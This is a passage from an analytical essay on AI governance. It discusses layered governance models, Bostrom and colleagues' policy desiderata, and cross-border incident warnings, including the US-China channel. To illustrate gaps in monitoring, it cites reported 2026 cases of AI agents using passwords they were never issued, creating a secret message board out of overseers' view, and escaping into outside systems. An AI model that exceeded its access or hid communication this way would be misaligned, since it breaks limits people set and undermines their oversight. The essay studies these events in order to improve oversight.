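| Social and legal | A ban on entering computer systems without permission; a duty to report; a rule on who compensates the clinic | Evidence of what the agent did and on whose authority |
| Ethical | The principle that an agent should not use access that nobody meant it to have | Real cases that show where the principle is unclear |
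| Technical | An agent identifier, a log, and limits on which passwords the agent may use | A usable definition of "permission"; a legal duty to keep the log |

The ethical principle has no effect on the agent until someone turns it into a check that a program can run. The clinic's system opens when it receives a correct password, so a valid password cannot be the test of permission. A better test is whether the hospital issued that password to that agent for that task. *The Social Responsibility Stack* (Basir, 2025) describes a general method in which designers break a value into parts, choose something measurable for each part, and set a limit that the system must not cross. For the hospital, the measure could be the number of times the agent logs in with a password that the hospital had not issued to it, with a limit of zero.

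The law, in turn, depends on evidence from the technical layer. The clinic's records show only that someone used a valid password. Before it can hold anyone responsible, the clinic has to learn that an agent was involved, whose agent it was, and who gave it the task. *AI Identity* (2026) reports that no technical standard covers this whole chain of delegation and that no jurisdiction has established a liability framework for autonomous agents. *The Internet of Physical AI Agents* (2026) proposes public registries and transparency logs, under neutral management, for drones, robots and other physical agents. Similar registries and logs for software agents might let the clinic look up the intruder.

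This evidence would go straight from the technical layer to the legal one. Strict network layering forbids this, but Gasser and Almeida allow it because they expect instruments to work together across layers. They do not specify what should pass between the layers or who should send it, so the clinic might not know whom to call even if every layer had a good instrument. In *Modularity Theory and Internet Regulation* (2016), Yoo similarly warns that modular systems can produce poor outcomes for the system as a whole.

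Regulators also have to choose which layer to act on. In *The Layers Principle*, Solum and Chung (2004) argue that internet law should act as close as possible to the layer it is meant to affect, because otherwise it restricts more than it should and still misses some of its target. One of their cases is Myanmar's policy of cutting the wire. Disconnecting the hospital from the internet to stop its agent would likewise stop everything else the hospital does online, while another agent with the same password could still enter the clinic's system from elsewhere.

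### What the model leaves out

Gasser and Almeida write that AI applications often evolve "in ways that are at times unforeseen by the systems' designers". But they say this when describing AI, and do not return to it when they set out the layers.

The most serious gap is monitoring. Their principle of auditability means that someone could examine a system, but they do not say who would do so after release, how often, or what would happen next. Basir's framework has six layers and works more like a thermostat, which measures the temperature, compares it with a setting and corrects the difference. Its fifth layer continuously audits the system in use, and its sixth gives governance bodies the authority to intervene. In his example of an AI that helps decide which patients to treat first, the system has to satisfy

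$$\left|\text{FNR}_i - \text{FNR}_j\right| \le \epsilon$$

for every two groups of patients *i* and *j*. FNR, the false-negative rate, is the share of urgent cases that the system wrongly rates as not urgent, and $\epsilon$ is the largest gap that the designers will accept. If $\epsilon$ is 3 percentage points and an audit finds that the system misses 8% of urgent cases in one group and 13% in another, the gap of 5 points would lead staff to escalate the problem or return to an earlier version.

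A loop like this catches only what somebody thought to measure. The gap between groups could have been zero even on the day the agent broke into the clinic. Basir uses simulations and scenario analysis to anticipate surprises, but these have the same weakness. OpenAI probably wouldn't have set a limit on secret message boards before its agents made one. The loop also has to include complaints from people like the clinic's displaced patient.

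Gasser and Almeida's technical layer consists of the algorithms and data inside a system, with no separate place for behaviour that arises between systems. More recent proposals add one. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) has a middle layer for interactions between agents, which includes shared protocols and ways to detect failures that spread from one agent to the next. *The Agentic Regulator* (2025), a proposal for finance, would have regulators run their own AI agents on anonymised data from many institutions. If a regulator did the same for hospitals, it might find that scheduling agents across many of them had begun to borrow passwords. To stop them, the regulator would need to know whose agents they were, so someone would need the authority to reverse the anonymisation.

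The article also gives little detail on enforcement. The agency in the model's top layer could certify systems, but Gasser and Almeida do not discuss whether it could demand documents, impose fines or halt an agent. Interoperability is the right aim when countries disagree, but they do not explain how to settle a dispute. If the clinic were abroad, the two governments might disagree about whether the login was a crime, or whether the hospital could send logs containing patients' names across the border.

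### Whether a heuristic needs these things

Gasser and Almeida call their model "a helpful heuristic" for showing how principles, policies, norms and laws can work together. A five-page paper offering a heuristic should not be expected to contain an inspection regime or a treaty, which is a good answer to the complaints about enforcement and disputes.

Keeping the model informal also has an advantage. Yoo cautions that regulators who write an architecture into law may lock it in after the technology has changed. A 2017 statute built around algorithms and data, for example, would have had no obvious place for an agent's passwords and tools. Yoo also cautions that engineering terms can give a value judgement "a veneer of technological legitimacy".

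The defence of the model as a heuristic is weaker for monitoring. A heuristic is useful when it reminds people of things they would otherwise forget, and none of the three layers prompts anyone to ask what a system will be doing next month. An official could find a sensible instrument for each layer, conclude that the work was finished, and leave nobody watching the system.

The layered model also does not include the question of who has the power to intervene. Gasser and Almeida cite the paper in which Clark offers a remedy, control point analysis, but they do not use the method. The analyst traces the steps of an action and identifies who controls each one. The hospital could have kept passwords out of old emails. The supplier of the agent's login tool could have made the tool refuse passwords from unapproved sources. The model's provider could have flagged the attempt, and the clinic could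 have asked for a second proof of identity. This exercise takes a few minutes and identifies four organisations that could have prevented the break-in, or three if the hospital built the login tool itself.

### How later frameworks differ

Five years later, Gasser and Almeida were less confident in familiar instruments. In *Futures of Digital Governance*, a 2022 opinion piece in *Communications of the ACM*, they argue that societies nearly always apply old forms of governance to new digital problems, and may get stuck with them. They had called the EU's data protection law "a rich example" of regional governance in 2017, but by 2022 they thought it mostly followed "beaten paths". Their favourite exception is ICANN, a non-profit multistakeholder body that coordinates the internet's names and numbers. They think traditional means are unlikely to cope with AI, but their evidence is mostly the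 expected scale of the problem. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* is more cautious, and says it is unclear whether existing institutions will adapt quickly enough to AI agents.

Gasser's 2024 chapter describes AI governance without the layers, as a "normative field" in which many bodies make overlapping rules and none has the final say. He compares it to a tropical garden rather than a formal one. He sorts rules by what they do. Constraining rules ban or restrict something, enabling rules help people develop or use AI, and levelling rules correct imbalances, including information asymmetries. A ban on borrowed passwords would be constraining, a sandbox for testing scheduling agents would be enabling, and a duty to label agents would be levelling. Audits and penalties can support all three kinds.

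This version covers more of what a regulator needs. Its instruments include post-market monitoring, and Gasser wants governance arrangements to include benchmarks and evaluation so that people can learn whether the arrangements work. He also gives evidence that a rule's form does not determine its effect. Research on privacy in the US and Europe found that awareness, leadership and professional culture inside organisations were critical to the results, whichever approach lawmakers had chosen. Another study found a significant gap between China's strict rules on generative AI and its willingness to enforce them. Gasser avoids detailed prescriptions because there is little evidence about what works.

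He does see promise in letting countries share parts of their systems without adopting the same laws. Tech Policy Press' *A Call for Modular Multistakeholder AI Governance*, for example, proposes that countries share standards for assessing AI systems while national regulators keep their enforcement powers. The hospital's country and the clinic's country could then accept the same test report on the agent and still punish a break-in under their own laws.

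*Understanding Global AI Governance Through a Three-Layer Framework* (Sabbah and Uziel, 2026), published by the legal site Lawfare, also uses three layers, but they divide the technology instead of the rules. The infrastructure layer contains chips and data centres, the logical layer contains models and protocols, and the social layer contains the applications people use. Sabbah and Uziel leave out Gasser's ethical layer because they prefer a simpler scheme that matches how companies operate. The scheme shows which part of the technology a law covers. For example, California's SB 53 applies mainly to the logical layer because it regulates developers of frontier models, whereas the EU's high-risk rules apply mainly to the social layer.

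Sabbah and Uziel acknowledge that agents do not fit neatly into this scheme. An agent plans and reasons in the logical layer and acts in the social one, so they treat it as a "vertical" that cuts across both. A rule for models would apply to the hospital's provider and a rule for uses would apply to the hospital, but the break-in resulted from the combination of model and use. Sabbah and Uziel intend their framework as a description and invite readers to propose changes. It is useful for showing who regulates what, but for agents the important question is how the layers interact.

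Other frameworks put more emphasis on who does the work. *A five-layer framework for AI governance* (2025) runs from laws through standards, assessment procedures and assessment tools to certification, and gives each layer a primary owner. In *A Practical Multilevel Governance Framework for Autonomous and Intelligent Systems*, Pöhler, Diepold and Wallach (2024) divide people and organisations into six levels: individual, team, organisation, industry, nation and international community. Higher levels set and enforce rules for lower ones, while information and proposals travel upwards. Links may skip levels, so a developer could take a concern directly to a national body.

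These upward links are the most useful addition to the 2017 model. At OpenAI, what a team saw in late May 2026 did not reach the leaders who ran the July response. Gasser and Almeida's layers would not have exposed this gap because all the parties were inside one company. The six-level framework shows it as a missing link between a team and its organisation. Pöhler and colleagues suggest an ombudsperson for staff concerns, continuing review of products after release, and an industry group in which companies' review boards compare unintended effects. They also propose a national technical body to monitor deployed systems and receive complaints, which would give the clinic a place to complain.

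Better links would not have corrected the on-call staff's decision of 27 June to let the test continue, because people only pass a message up if they think it is worth sending. Many of the proposed links inside and between companies are also voluntary, and Pöhler and colleagues admit that companies might see them as a burden.

Their answer at the international level is no firmer than Gasser and Almeida's. They doubt that countries could agree on the scope of a treaty with its own organisation, and suggest that a coordinating committee act as a "good faith broker" between the parties. Such a committee could bring the hospital's and the clinic's governments together to discuss the break-in, but could not make either government hand over the logs.

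## Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn's criteria for governing rapid change

Gasser and Almeida's layers help sort instruments, but a government also needs criteria for choosing between them, for example when deciding whether to put its effort into a treaty or a new agency. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018) offer twelve in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, which they call desiderata, meaning properties that a good policy should have. Nick Bostrom is a philosopher known for his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and all three worked at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. They released a first version of the paper in 2016, and the paper appeared in a book in 2020.

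Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn assume that superintelligence will arrive this century. They use the word for AI that far exceeds human abilities in general, whereas "SI" in current US official texts also covers ordinary AI. Superintelligence in their sense could do almost all human work, including research, and might make the economy grow many times faster. They ask what governments, companies and other organisations should want from policy if this happens, without arguing that it will.

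### How priorities should shift, whatever they were before

People disagree about what policy should aim for, and the paper does not try to settle the argument. Its method is to ask how unusual circumstances should change a person's priorities, whatever those priorities were. If someone gives an objective the weight *X* today, then under special circumstances *Y* they should give it the weight

$$f_Y(X)$$

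Two people might give different weights, from 0 to 1, to the objective of letting international inspectors into AI companies. Ines favours strong international bodies and gives it 0.6, while Karl puts national sovereignty first and gives it 0.1. If it then became possible for an accident at any AI company to kill people in every country, both would have a further reason to want inspectors, even Karl, because carelessness abroad would threaten the country whose independence he values. If the new danger adds 0.2 to everyone's weight, then $f_Y(X) = X + 0.2$, and Ines moves to 0.8 and Karl to 0.3. They disagree as much as before, but a diplomat could get both to accept somewhat more inspection without changing their values.

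Bostrom and colleagues call this a "vector field" approach. In mathematics, a vector field attaches an arrow to every point in a space. Here the points are political positions, and each arrow shows which way someone who holds that position should move. The move can also be more complex than a shift by a fixed amount. Someone who cares about economic equality, for example, might conclude that in a very rich world some kinds of inequality will stop mattering while others become more important.

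The method fails when the arrows have no pattern. Suppose Lena also starts at 0.6 but believes that superintelligence would turn any inspectorate into a weapon for whoever controls it, so her weight drops to 0.2. She and Ines started with the same weight but ended far apart, so no formula based on *X* alone can describe both. If every outlook reacts in its own way, *f* is only a "lookup table" with a separate entry for each. The analyst then has to defend one set of values or work through the sets one at a time.

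Bostrom and colleagues believe at least some patterns exist. They reject any pattern that would leave everyone worse off if everyone followed it. For example, AI might give two countries stronger reasons to attack each other, but neither would want "attack each other more" as a general rule. However, they support their patterns by argument rather than by asking people with different values how they would respond. Lena's reaction is reasonable, and the same worry appears below as an objection to one of the twelve criteria.

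### The four groups

| Group | What it concerns | Desiderata |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | The total benefit, and the danger of losing it | Expeditious progress; AI safety; conditional stabilization; non-turbulence |
| Allocation | Who gets wealth and power | Universal benefit; epsilon-magnanimity; continuity |
| Population | The creation and treatment of new beings, especially digital ones | Mind crime prevention; population policy |
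| Process | How decisions come about | First-principles thinking, wisdom and technical understanding; speed and decisiveness; adaptability |

Five of these criteria matter less for choosing an international instrument. Expeditious progress means reaching safe superintelligence soon enough for people now alive to benefit. Epsilon-magnanimity means a very rich world should spend at least a tiny share of its wealth on things that many people value and few oppose. If the world economy doubled about six times, 5% of it would pay everyone $40,000 a year. Continuity means avoiding needless upheaval in who holds wealth and power. Mind crime is the mistreatment of digital minds that can suffer. Population policy aims to prevent people from copying such minds so fast that the minds fall into poverty or dominate elections.

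### From circumstances to criteria

Each of the remaining seven follows from something unusual about the arrival of superintelligence.

The *AI safety* criterion follows from the risk of destruction, including human extinction, which Bostrom and colleagues think would not be very small. A good policy therefore devotes a lot of high-quality work to safety and encourages techniques that make AI behave as intended without excessive cost, delay or loss of performance. Cost and delay matter because developers in a race tend to drop precautions that slow them down. A company might accept a month of extra testing if it were a year ahead of its rivals, but probably not if it were a week ahead.

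The race is one example of a failure of global coordination. Another would occur if AI helped someone invent a cheap weapon of mass destruction that anyone could then build. *Conditional stabilization* is the requirement that someone take drastic measures in time if such a failure would otherwise lead to catastrophe. Bostrom and colleagues mention three possibilities: intensive global surveillance, strict suppression of dangerous technology or knowledge, and a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. In a set of slides, Bostrom (2017) recommended a milder version, in which AI research would stay open for now while trusted leading groups prepared to coordinate or pool their work and developed the ability to keep some science and algorithms to themselves.

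*Non-turbulence* is a criterion because of the speed and size of the change. Old agreements may break down, and legislators may rush through bad rules or pass good ones too late. The danger is greater between countries than within them, because international institutions are weaker and usually take years or decades to agree on anything new.

*Universal benefit* means that everyone should get a share of the gains from superintelligence. Fairness requires this because superintelligence would also endanger people who had no part in creating it. The paper's example is a little girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI but bears her share of the risk. Bostrom and colleagues generalise this into a Risk Compensation Principle: policymakers should consider compensating people for risks that others impose on them, especially where nobody could pay full compensation after the harm.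 Suppose a project has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing everyone, and a life is valued at $1 million. Each person then bears an expected loss of $1,000, which comes to about $8 trillion for 8 billion people. Nobody could recover this through ordinary liability, because the accident would leave no victims to sue and no company to pay. Bostrom and colleagues also sensibly caution that charging innovators for the risks they spread, while ignoring the benefits they spread, could discourage useful experiments.

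Officials would need *technical understanding* because the most important fact in the situation would be an invention. Those who see AI as a black box have to choose between experts whose conflicting advice they cannot assess. Bostrom and colleagues include technical understanding in the same desideratum as first-principles thinking, which is needed because old assumptions may no longer hold, and wisdom, which they define as reliably getting the most important things at least roughly right. There are good grounds for asking for judgement as well as understanding, since OpenAI's on-call staff presumably understood the technology when they let the test continue on 27 June 2026.

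The *speed and decisiveness* criterion follows from the pace of events, which might require governments to agree on global arrangements much faster than they now negotiate and ratify treaties. A policy also meets this criterion if it slows AI development enough for ordinary decision-making to keep up.

*Adaptability* is necessary because superintelligence could undermine principles that people now take for granted. Much of law and diplomacy, for example, depends on consent. Bostrom and colleagues imagine a "super-persuader", an AI that could talk almost anyone into almost any deal. A country's signature on a treaty would mean little if its negotiators had faced such a system alone. One remedy would be to treat consent as valid only if the human side had a qualified AI adviser. This or any other remedy requires a governance system that can change its rules about what counts as agreement.

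### A slow treaty and a fast agency

A forty-country treaty on safety rules for training powerful AI models might take six years from the first meeting to the last ratification. A standing body run by a council of fifteen countries could, if ten of them agreed, order any AI company in its member states to stop training within 24 hours.

| Criterion | The treaty | The standing body |
|---|---|---|
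| AI safety | Holds rivals to the same precautions, so careful companies lose less | Can halt a dangerous run but does little to make ordinary runs safer |
| Conditional stabilization | No help against a danger that arrives before year six | Works if companies obey or members can force them to |
| Non-turbulence | Gives everyone a stable rule to plan around | Each order disrupts work, but may prevent worse disruption |
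| Universal benefit | Can include payments to countries with no AI companies | Protects outsiders but pays them nothing |
| Technical understanding | Fixes what negotiators knew when they wrote the text | Permanent staff can keep learning |
| Speed and decisiveness | Years | One day |
| Adaptability | Amendments may need ratification again | The council can reinterpret its powers, for good or ill |

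If companies replace their leading models every six months, the treaty's first draft will be twelve generations out of date when it takes effect. The standing body avoids this problem, but its speed conflicts with other criteria. Ten governments could stop a company's main project within 24 hours, before the company had a proper chance to explain itself. Giving an institution that power would also conflict with continuity, because it would greatly change who controls AI.

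Other criteria also conflict. The girl in Azerbaijan has a claim to a say in a decision that may save or kill her, but her country might not be one of the fifteen on the council, and adding more countries would slow the council down. Rules that are easy to adapt are harder to plan around. A halt that protects people from a dangerous model also delays any medicines a safe one might have helped discover.

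One way to reduce the conflict between speed and consent is to have the treaty create the council. Countries would first argue at length about who may order a halt and on what evidence, and the council would then act quickly within those limits. There would still be no treaty or council during the six years of negotiation.

### The missing weights

Bostrom and colleagues do not rank the twelve desiderata or explain how to trade one off against another, so policymakers who agree on the direction of change may still choose different policies.

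Suppose two ministers care only about speed and continuity. They give the treaty 2 out of 10 for speed and 8 for continuity, and the standing body 9 and 4. If a minister gives speed the weight *w* and continuity the rest, the totals are

$$\text{treaty: } 2w + 8(1-w) = 8 - 6w$$

$$\text{body: } 9w + 4(1-w) = 4 + 5w$$

The standing body scores higher than the treaty when *w* is above 4/11, or about 0.36. If both ministers accept the advice that superintelligence makes speed more important and add 0.2 to its weight, they end up supporting different instruments. One goes from 0.1 to 0.3 and still prefers the treaty, while the other goes from 0.3 to 0.5 and switches to the standing body.

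The paper recommends more emphasis on both continuity and speed, but in this calculation the two weights add up to 1, so one can rise only if the other falls. Bostrom and colleagues could correctly answer that they are comparing the twelve criteria with everything else governments care about, so all twelve can gain weight at the expense of, say, keeping down the cost of regulation. But this does not help a minister choose between two options that differ mainly in how they score on the twelve criteria.

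Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn write that the list may be incomplete and leave concrete proposals to further research, since a good proposal depends on the abilities, resources and political constraints of whoever carries it out. The list can then be read as a set of questions to ask about a proposal. Had the forty countries used it, they would at least have had to ask what they would do in an emergency during the second year of talks.

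### Surveillance and a single world authority

Conditional stabilization is the most worrying of the twelve criteria, because two of its three examples are worldwide surveillance and a single world authority. A tyrant who controlled either could be very hard to remove.

Bostrom developed the idea in a later paper, *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). The hypothesis is that technology will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its present "semi-anarchic" condition. In this condition, states cannot reliably stop small groups from doing terrible things, no institution can reliably make states cooperate on vital matters, and people have many different motives, so that a few would destroy civilisation even if it badly harmed them too. Bostrom says it is an open question whether the hypothesis is true. He argues that a general solution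 would require both extremely effective policing and strong global governance.

In the version of such policing that Bostrom describes, everyone would wear a device around the neck with cameras and microphones, AI would analyse the recordings, and officers would look into anything suspicious. At about $140 per person a year, this would cost less than 1% of world output. Bostrom calls such a system, built in advance and kept on standby, "turnkey totalitarianism". He also warns that a captured world government could end political progress, because nobody would be left outside it to try an alternative.

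*Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, described Bostrom's plan as a one-size-fits-all antidote, but a commenter replied that he goes on to discuss the dangers. Bostrom explicitly declines to judge whether, overall, the world should move in this direction. He also suggests a safeguard, "structured transparency", in which several independent parties must agree before the system can operate, and each official sees only the information that a task requires.

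The "if" in conditional stabilization gives less protection than it seems to, because someone has to build the worldwide monitoring system before it is needed. Bostrom stresses that nobody can build one in the week when it becomes necessary. The risk of abuse therefore begins when the system is built, even if the emergency never comes, and he admits that a system on standby may make oppression more likely. He also writes that, as far as this argument goes, one superpower able to impose a solution on everybody else would be enough. That would satisfy conditional stabilization without the consent of most of the world, which is what Lena feared.

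Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world steadily more vulnerable in this way and warns against relying too heavily on governance. If he is right, the case for building such powers in advance is much weaker.

A better reply for AI is that stabilization could be far narrower. As long as the most dangerous models need large data centres to train, inspectors could watch a few companies instead of several billion people. Bostrom himself advises starting with partial measures, though his examples come mostly from biology: tracking key materials, checking the backgrounds of laboratory staff and improving channels for whistleblowers. But narrow measures would stop working if anyone could download a sufficiently dangerous model, because inspectors would have to look for it on private computers. Countries that dislike mass surveillance therefore have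 a strong reason to control the release of such models.

### Speed and legitimacy

Legitimacy is not one of the twelve desiderata. Bostrom and colleagues discuss it only as one of the principles that superintelligence might undermine, along with consent, political participation and accountability. They write that governments may have to abandon some such principles, reinterpret others and guard others more carefully, but do not say which. A council that acts within 24 hours could meet the criteria for speed and decisiveness even if most of the world's people had no say in it.

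The best reply is that governments could also meet the speed criterion by slowing AI development instead of speeding up their own decisions. Parliaments and courts could then keep their usual roles. But a country that slows alone may only fall behind, so several would have to agree first, and they would have to do so at the ordinary pace of diplomacy.

Bostrom (2025) later argues, in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, that regulation alone cannot keep up with very fast progress, just as nobody can run a military campaign by issuing rules. ("AGI", artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most kinds of intellectual work.) Officials would have to work closely with the developer, perhaps by meeting its leaders regularly or by placing staff inside the company, as the SAFE AI Act would do in the United States. This would be faster than a treaty, but Bostrom observes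 that the faster events move, the more the outcome depends on the values and competence of the people who happen to hold key posts. Citizens of other countries would not have chosen any of these people.

### Shares in the company that builds it

The 2025 paper mainly proposes that one or more companies develop AGI under rules set by a government, probably that of the United States, and that people and governments all over the world be able to buy shares. Bostrom thinks this model could start at once because it resembles the present situation and uses property law that already works, whereas international organisations might take years or decades to become effective. He later wrote that he put the model forward so that people could compare it with others, not out of great conviction.

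This changes the picture for universal benefit, which the earlier paper had left without a mechanism. Bostrom compares his model with a US government project using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, where everyone has the same, to nearly 1, where one person has everything. Americans are about 4.2% of the world's population. If they owned the project in equal shares and everyone else owned nothing, the coefficient would be

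$$G = 1 - 0.042 \approx 0.96$$

Bostrom estimates a figure of 0.90 to 0.92 for worldwide share ownership, where 0 would mean an equal share for every person. His model is less unequal than the national project, but still extremely unequal. He answers that current power-holders would be unlikely to accept equal shares, and that charities, governments and investment funds could buy shares for the poor. The girl in Azerbaijan would still bear the risk automatically, but would share in the gains only if somebody chose to include her.

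Two of Bostrom's ideas could make international instruments work better. He suggests reserving the shares with the most votes for citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI, which would give governments a reason to join. He also describes a lock on the company's data centres. Each country in a group holds a cryptographic key and regularly sends a signed message, and the machines run only while enough messages arrive. With fifteen countries and a minimum of six messages, the machines would keep running if nine countries stopped sending messages, but would stop if a tenth did.

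Bostrom wanted the lock to discourage the host government from seizing the company. The imagined standing body could use the same lock to enforce its vote of ten out of fifteen without relying on the company to obey. But the host government would still control the building and might find a way to remove the lock.

### When to pause

A treaty with no end date would score badly on expeditious progress, and Bostrom has since given that criterion more importance. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. In his simplest model, people now have 40 years left on average and would have 1,400 if superintelligence went well, because it would defeat ageing. Launching it at a risk *x* of killing everyone raises average life expectancy if

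$$(1-x) \times 1{,}400 > 40$$

which holds for any risk below about 97%.

This number depends on the assumption of 1,400 years and on counting only people alive today. Bostrom treats the loss of future generations through extinction as a separate question, though not an unimportant one. The calculation also compares launching now with never launching. When waiting can make the system safer, the best course in his models is often to develop the technology quickly and then pause for a while before full use. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, nevertheless reads the paper as an argument for acceleration and finds that position abhorrent in present circumstances.

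The more useful result for governance is that a launch rule that responds to evidence works better than a fixed date. In one model, developers test the system repeatedly as they make it safer, launching sooner if it passes and waiting longer if it fails. Bostrom notes that such tests are valuable only if decision-makers are willing and able to act on them. An international body could help by delaying a launch until the system passed, which takes less power than a permanent ban. It would need the authority to lift the pause as well as impose it, since Bostrom also warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

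### Using the criteria for today's agents

Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn did not design a monitoring system for present-day AI. Their paper does not specify what an agent's log should contain, which incidents a company must report, who should read the reports or how a regulator could detect another secret message board.

Some of the criteria apply anyway. The paper derives each criterion from a special circumstance, so a criterion applies now to the extent that its circumstance already exists. Events already move fast, as officials' slow response to the Hugging Face intrusion showed. People also already face risks they never agreed to, though on a smaller scale, since Hugging Face had no part in OpenAI's test. The case for compensating such people in advance is weaker, because Hugging Face survived and can sue.

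The enormous wealth that epsilon-magnanimity assumes has not arrived, and no one has to protect an election from copied digital voters. It is harder to say whether conditional stabilization applies yet. The agents that escaped in 2026 did far too little damage to justify a world authority or the monitoring of whole populations. Their escape does support a modest version of the idea, in which governments agree before the next escape on who may order a halt and how they will contact one another.

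## Warning other countries of an AI incident

OpenAI eventually told Australia that one of its agents had got into an Australian government portal in June 2026 by emailing a general public inbox. Governments could avoid such improvisation by agreeing in advance what triggers a warning, who sends it and how fast, what it contains, who may read it, and what the receiving country must do. They made such agreements for nuclear accidents and epidemics long ago, with mixed results.

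### Nuclear accidents and epidemics

When a reactor at Chernobyl exploded early on 26 April 1986, the Soviet Union did not warn its neighbours. Radiation alarms went off at a Swedish power station on the morning of 28 April, and the Soviet government announced the accident that evening, nearly three days after the explosion. In September, members of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) adopted the *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*. They were able to finish it within five months partly because the agency had published voluntary guidelines on the subject the year before.

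The convention applies when an accident releases, or is likely to release, radioactive material that may cross a border and affect another country's safety. The country responsible must notify the IAEA and any country that may be affected "forthwith". It first reports the time, place and nature of the accident, then adds the cause, the size of the release and the weather as it learns them. Every member names a contact point that is available at all hours. The convention sets no deadline in hours and lets countries decide whether to report accidents with nuclear weapons.

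In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across much of Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive substance, but no country reported an accident. Scientists traced it to the southern Urals, where Russia reprocesses nuclear fuel, but Russia denied being the source. The levels over most of Europe were too low to endanger health, so even a government that admitted the release could have argued that it did not affect other countries' safety enough to require notifying them.

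When SARS appeared in southern China in November 2002, international rules required countries to report only cholera, plague and yellow fever. China sent the World Health Organization (WHO) its first official report of SARS in February 2003. The *International Health Regulations* (2005) replaced the list of three diseases with four criteria: the event has a serious impact on public health, it is unusual or unexpected, it could spread to other countries, and it could lead to restrictions on travel or trade. A country must notify the WHO of any event that meets at least two of them. It must always report a few diseases, such as smallpox.

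National officials have 48 hours to assess an urgent event and 24 more to report it to the WHO. The WHO can also act on information from unofficial sources and ask a government to explain it, and the government must send a first reply within 24 hours. On 31 December 2019 the WHO found a statement about unexplained pneumonia on the website of Wuhan's health commission. It asked China for information on 1 January and received it on 3 January, a day after the deadline.

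Countries that report promptly may suffer for it. South Africa told the WHO about the Omicron variant of the coronavirus on 24 November 2021, and within two days Britain, the EU and the United States had announced travel restrictions. The International Health Regulations require countries responding to a warning to impose no more restrictions than necessary, but the WHO cannot punish countries that break this rule.

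For AI, the four questions are a better model than a list, because governments can't list behaviour they haven't foreseen. An AI version of them might ask whether an agent did serious harm or still could, whether it acted without instructions, whether it reached systems in another country, and whether that country might mistake the event for an attack. The answer would be yes to at least two of these for the breach of the Australian portal, and normally to one for an agent's failed attempt to leave a sealed laboratory. Governments could add a short list of events that always require a notice, such as an agent entering a foreign power grid, so that officials don't lose a day debating obvious cases.

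### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have agreed to warn each other about AI incidents but have published very little about how they will do it. In May 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to start government talks on AI. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) points out that the two countries had held no official AI dialogue for two years. On 20 September, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed an alert system to Chinese officials in New York. In *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that the proposal left out US controls on chip exports, among the most contentious issues between the two countries.

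The United States and China announced an agreement after Xi's state visit, each publishing its own text: the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026). Both texts provide for a regular dialogue on risks and benefits and a "bilateral communication channel". The American text sets up the channel for "SI incidents" and schedules the next exchange "by November 2026", while the Chinese text has "AI incidents" and "in November 2026".

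*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that Trump adopted the name "super intelligence", or SI, because he dislikes the term "artificial intelligence". The White House said that both sides had agreed to use the new name, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). China's English text does not mention this agreement and uses "AI" throughout. The two terms mean the same thing here, so the channel should cover ordinary agents as well as systems that exceed human ability.

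The names governments use for the technology could still cause trouble in an emergency. An official who knows "superintelligence" only in Bostrom's sense might think that an escaped coding agent doesn't count as one. The governments could avoid this by defining an incident by what the system did, such as entering a foreign network without permission.

| | Nuclear convention | Health regulations | US-China channel |
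|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A release that may cross a border and matter for another country's safety | Two yeses to four questions, or a listed disease | An "incident", with no definition |
| Sender | The country responsible for the accident | A national contact point | Not stated |
| Deadline | "Forthwith" | 24 hours after assessment | Not stated |
| Contents | Time, place and nature, then technical details | Case numbers, laboratory results, measures taken | Not stated |
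| Readers | Countries at risk and the IAEA | The WHO, which passes on what others need | The two governments |
| Receiver's duties | None to act on the warning | Restrict travel and trade no more than necessary | Not stated |

The American text does not define an incident, as Stan (2026) observes in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. Berkowitz adds that it is unclear what kinds of notice each side would give. By mid-November neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

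The choice of operator matters because a warning can arrive in a country without reaching the people who need it. In January 1995, Russian radar operators mistook a Norwegian research rocket for a possible missile, and President Boris Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase was activated. Norway had told Russia about the launch weeks earlier, but the message had not reached the radar crews. The US and China have also had trouble with hotlines. After the US shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined the Pentagon's request for a call.

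Time zones also make a response time necessary. A warning sent from Washington at three on a Friday afternoon in winter reaches Beijing at four on Saturday morning. If nobody is on duty there until Monday, the agent will have had two days to spread.

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said that the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed on "minimum guardrails", and that Trump said they had discussed superintelligence without defining it.

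The next day Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how this would work.

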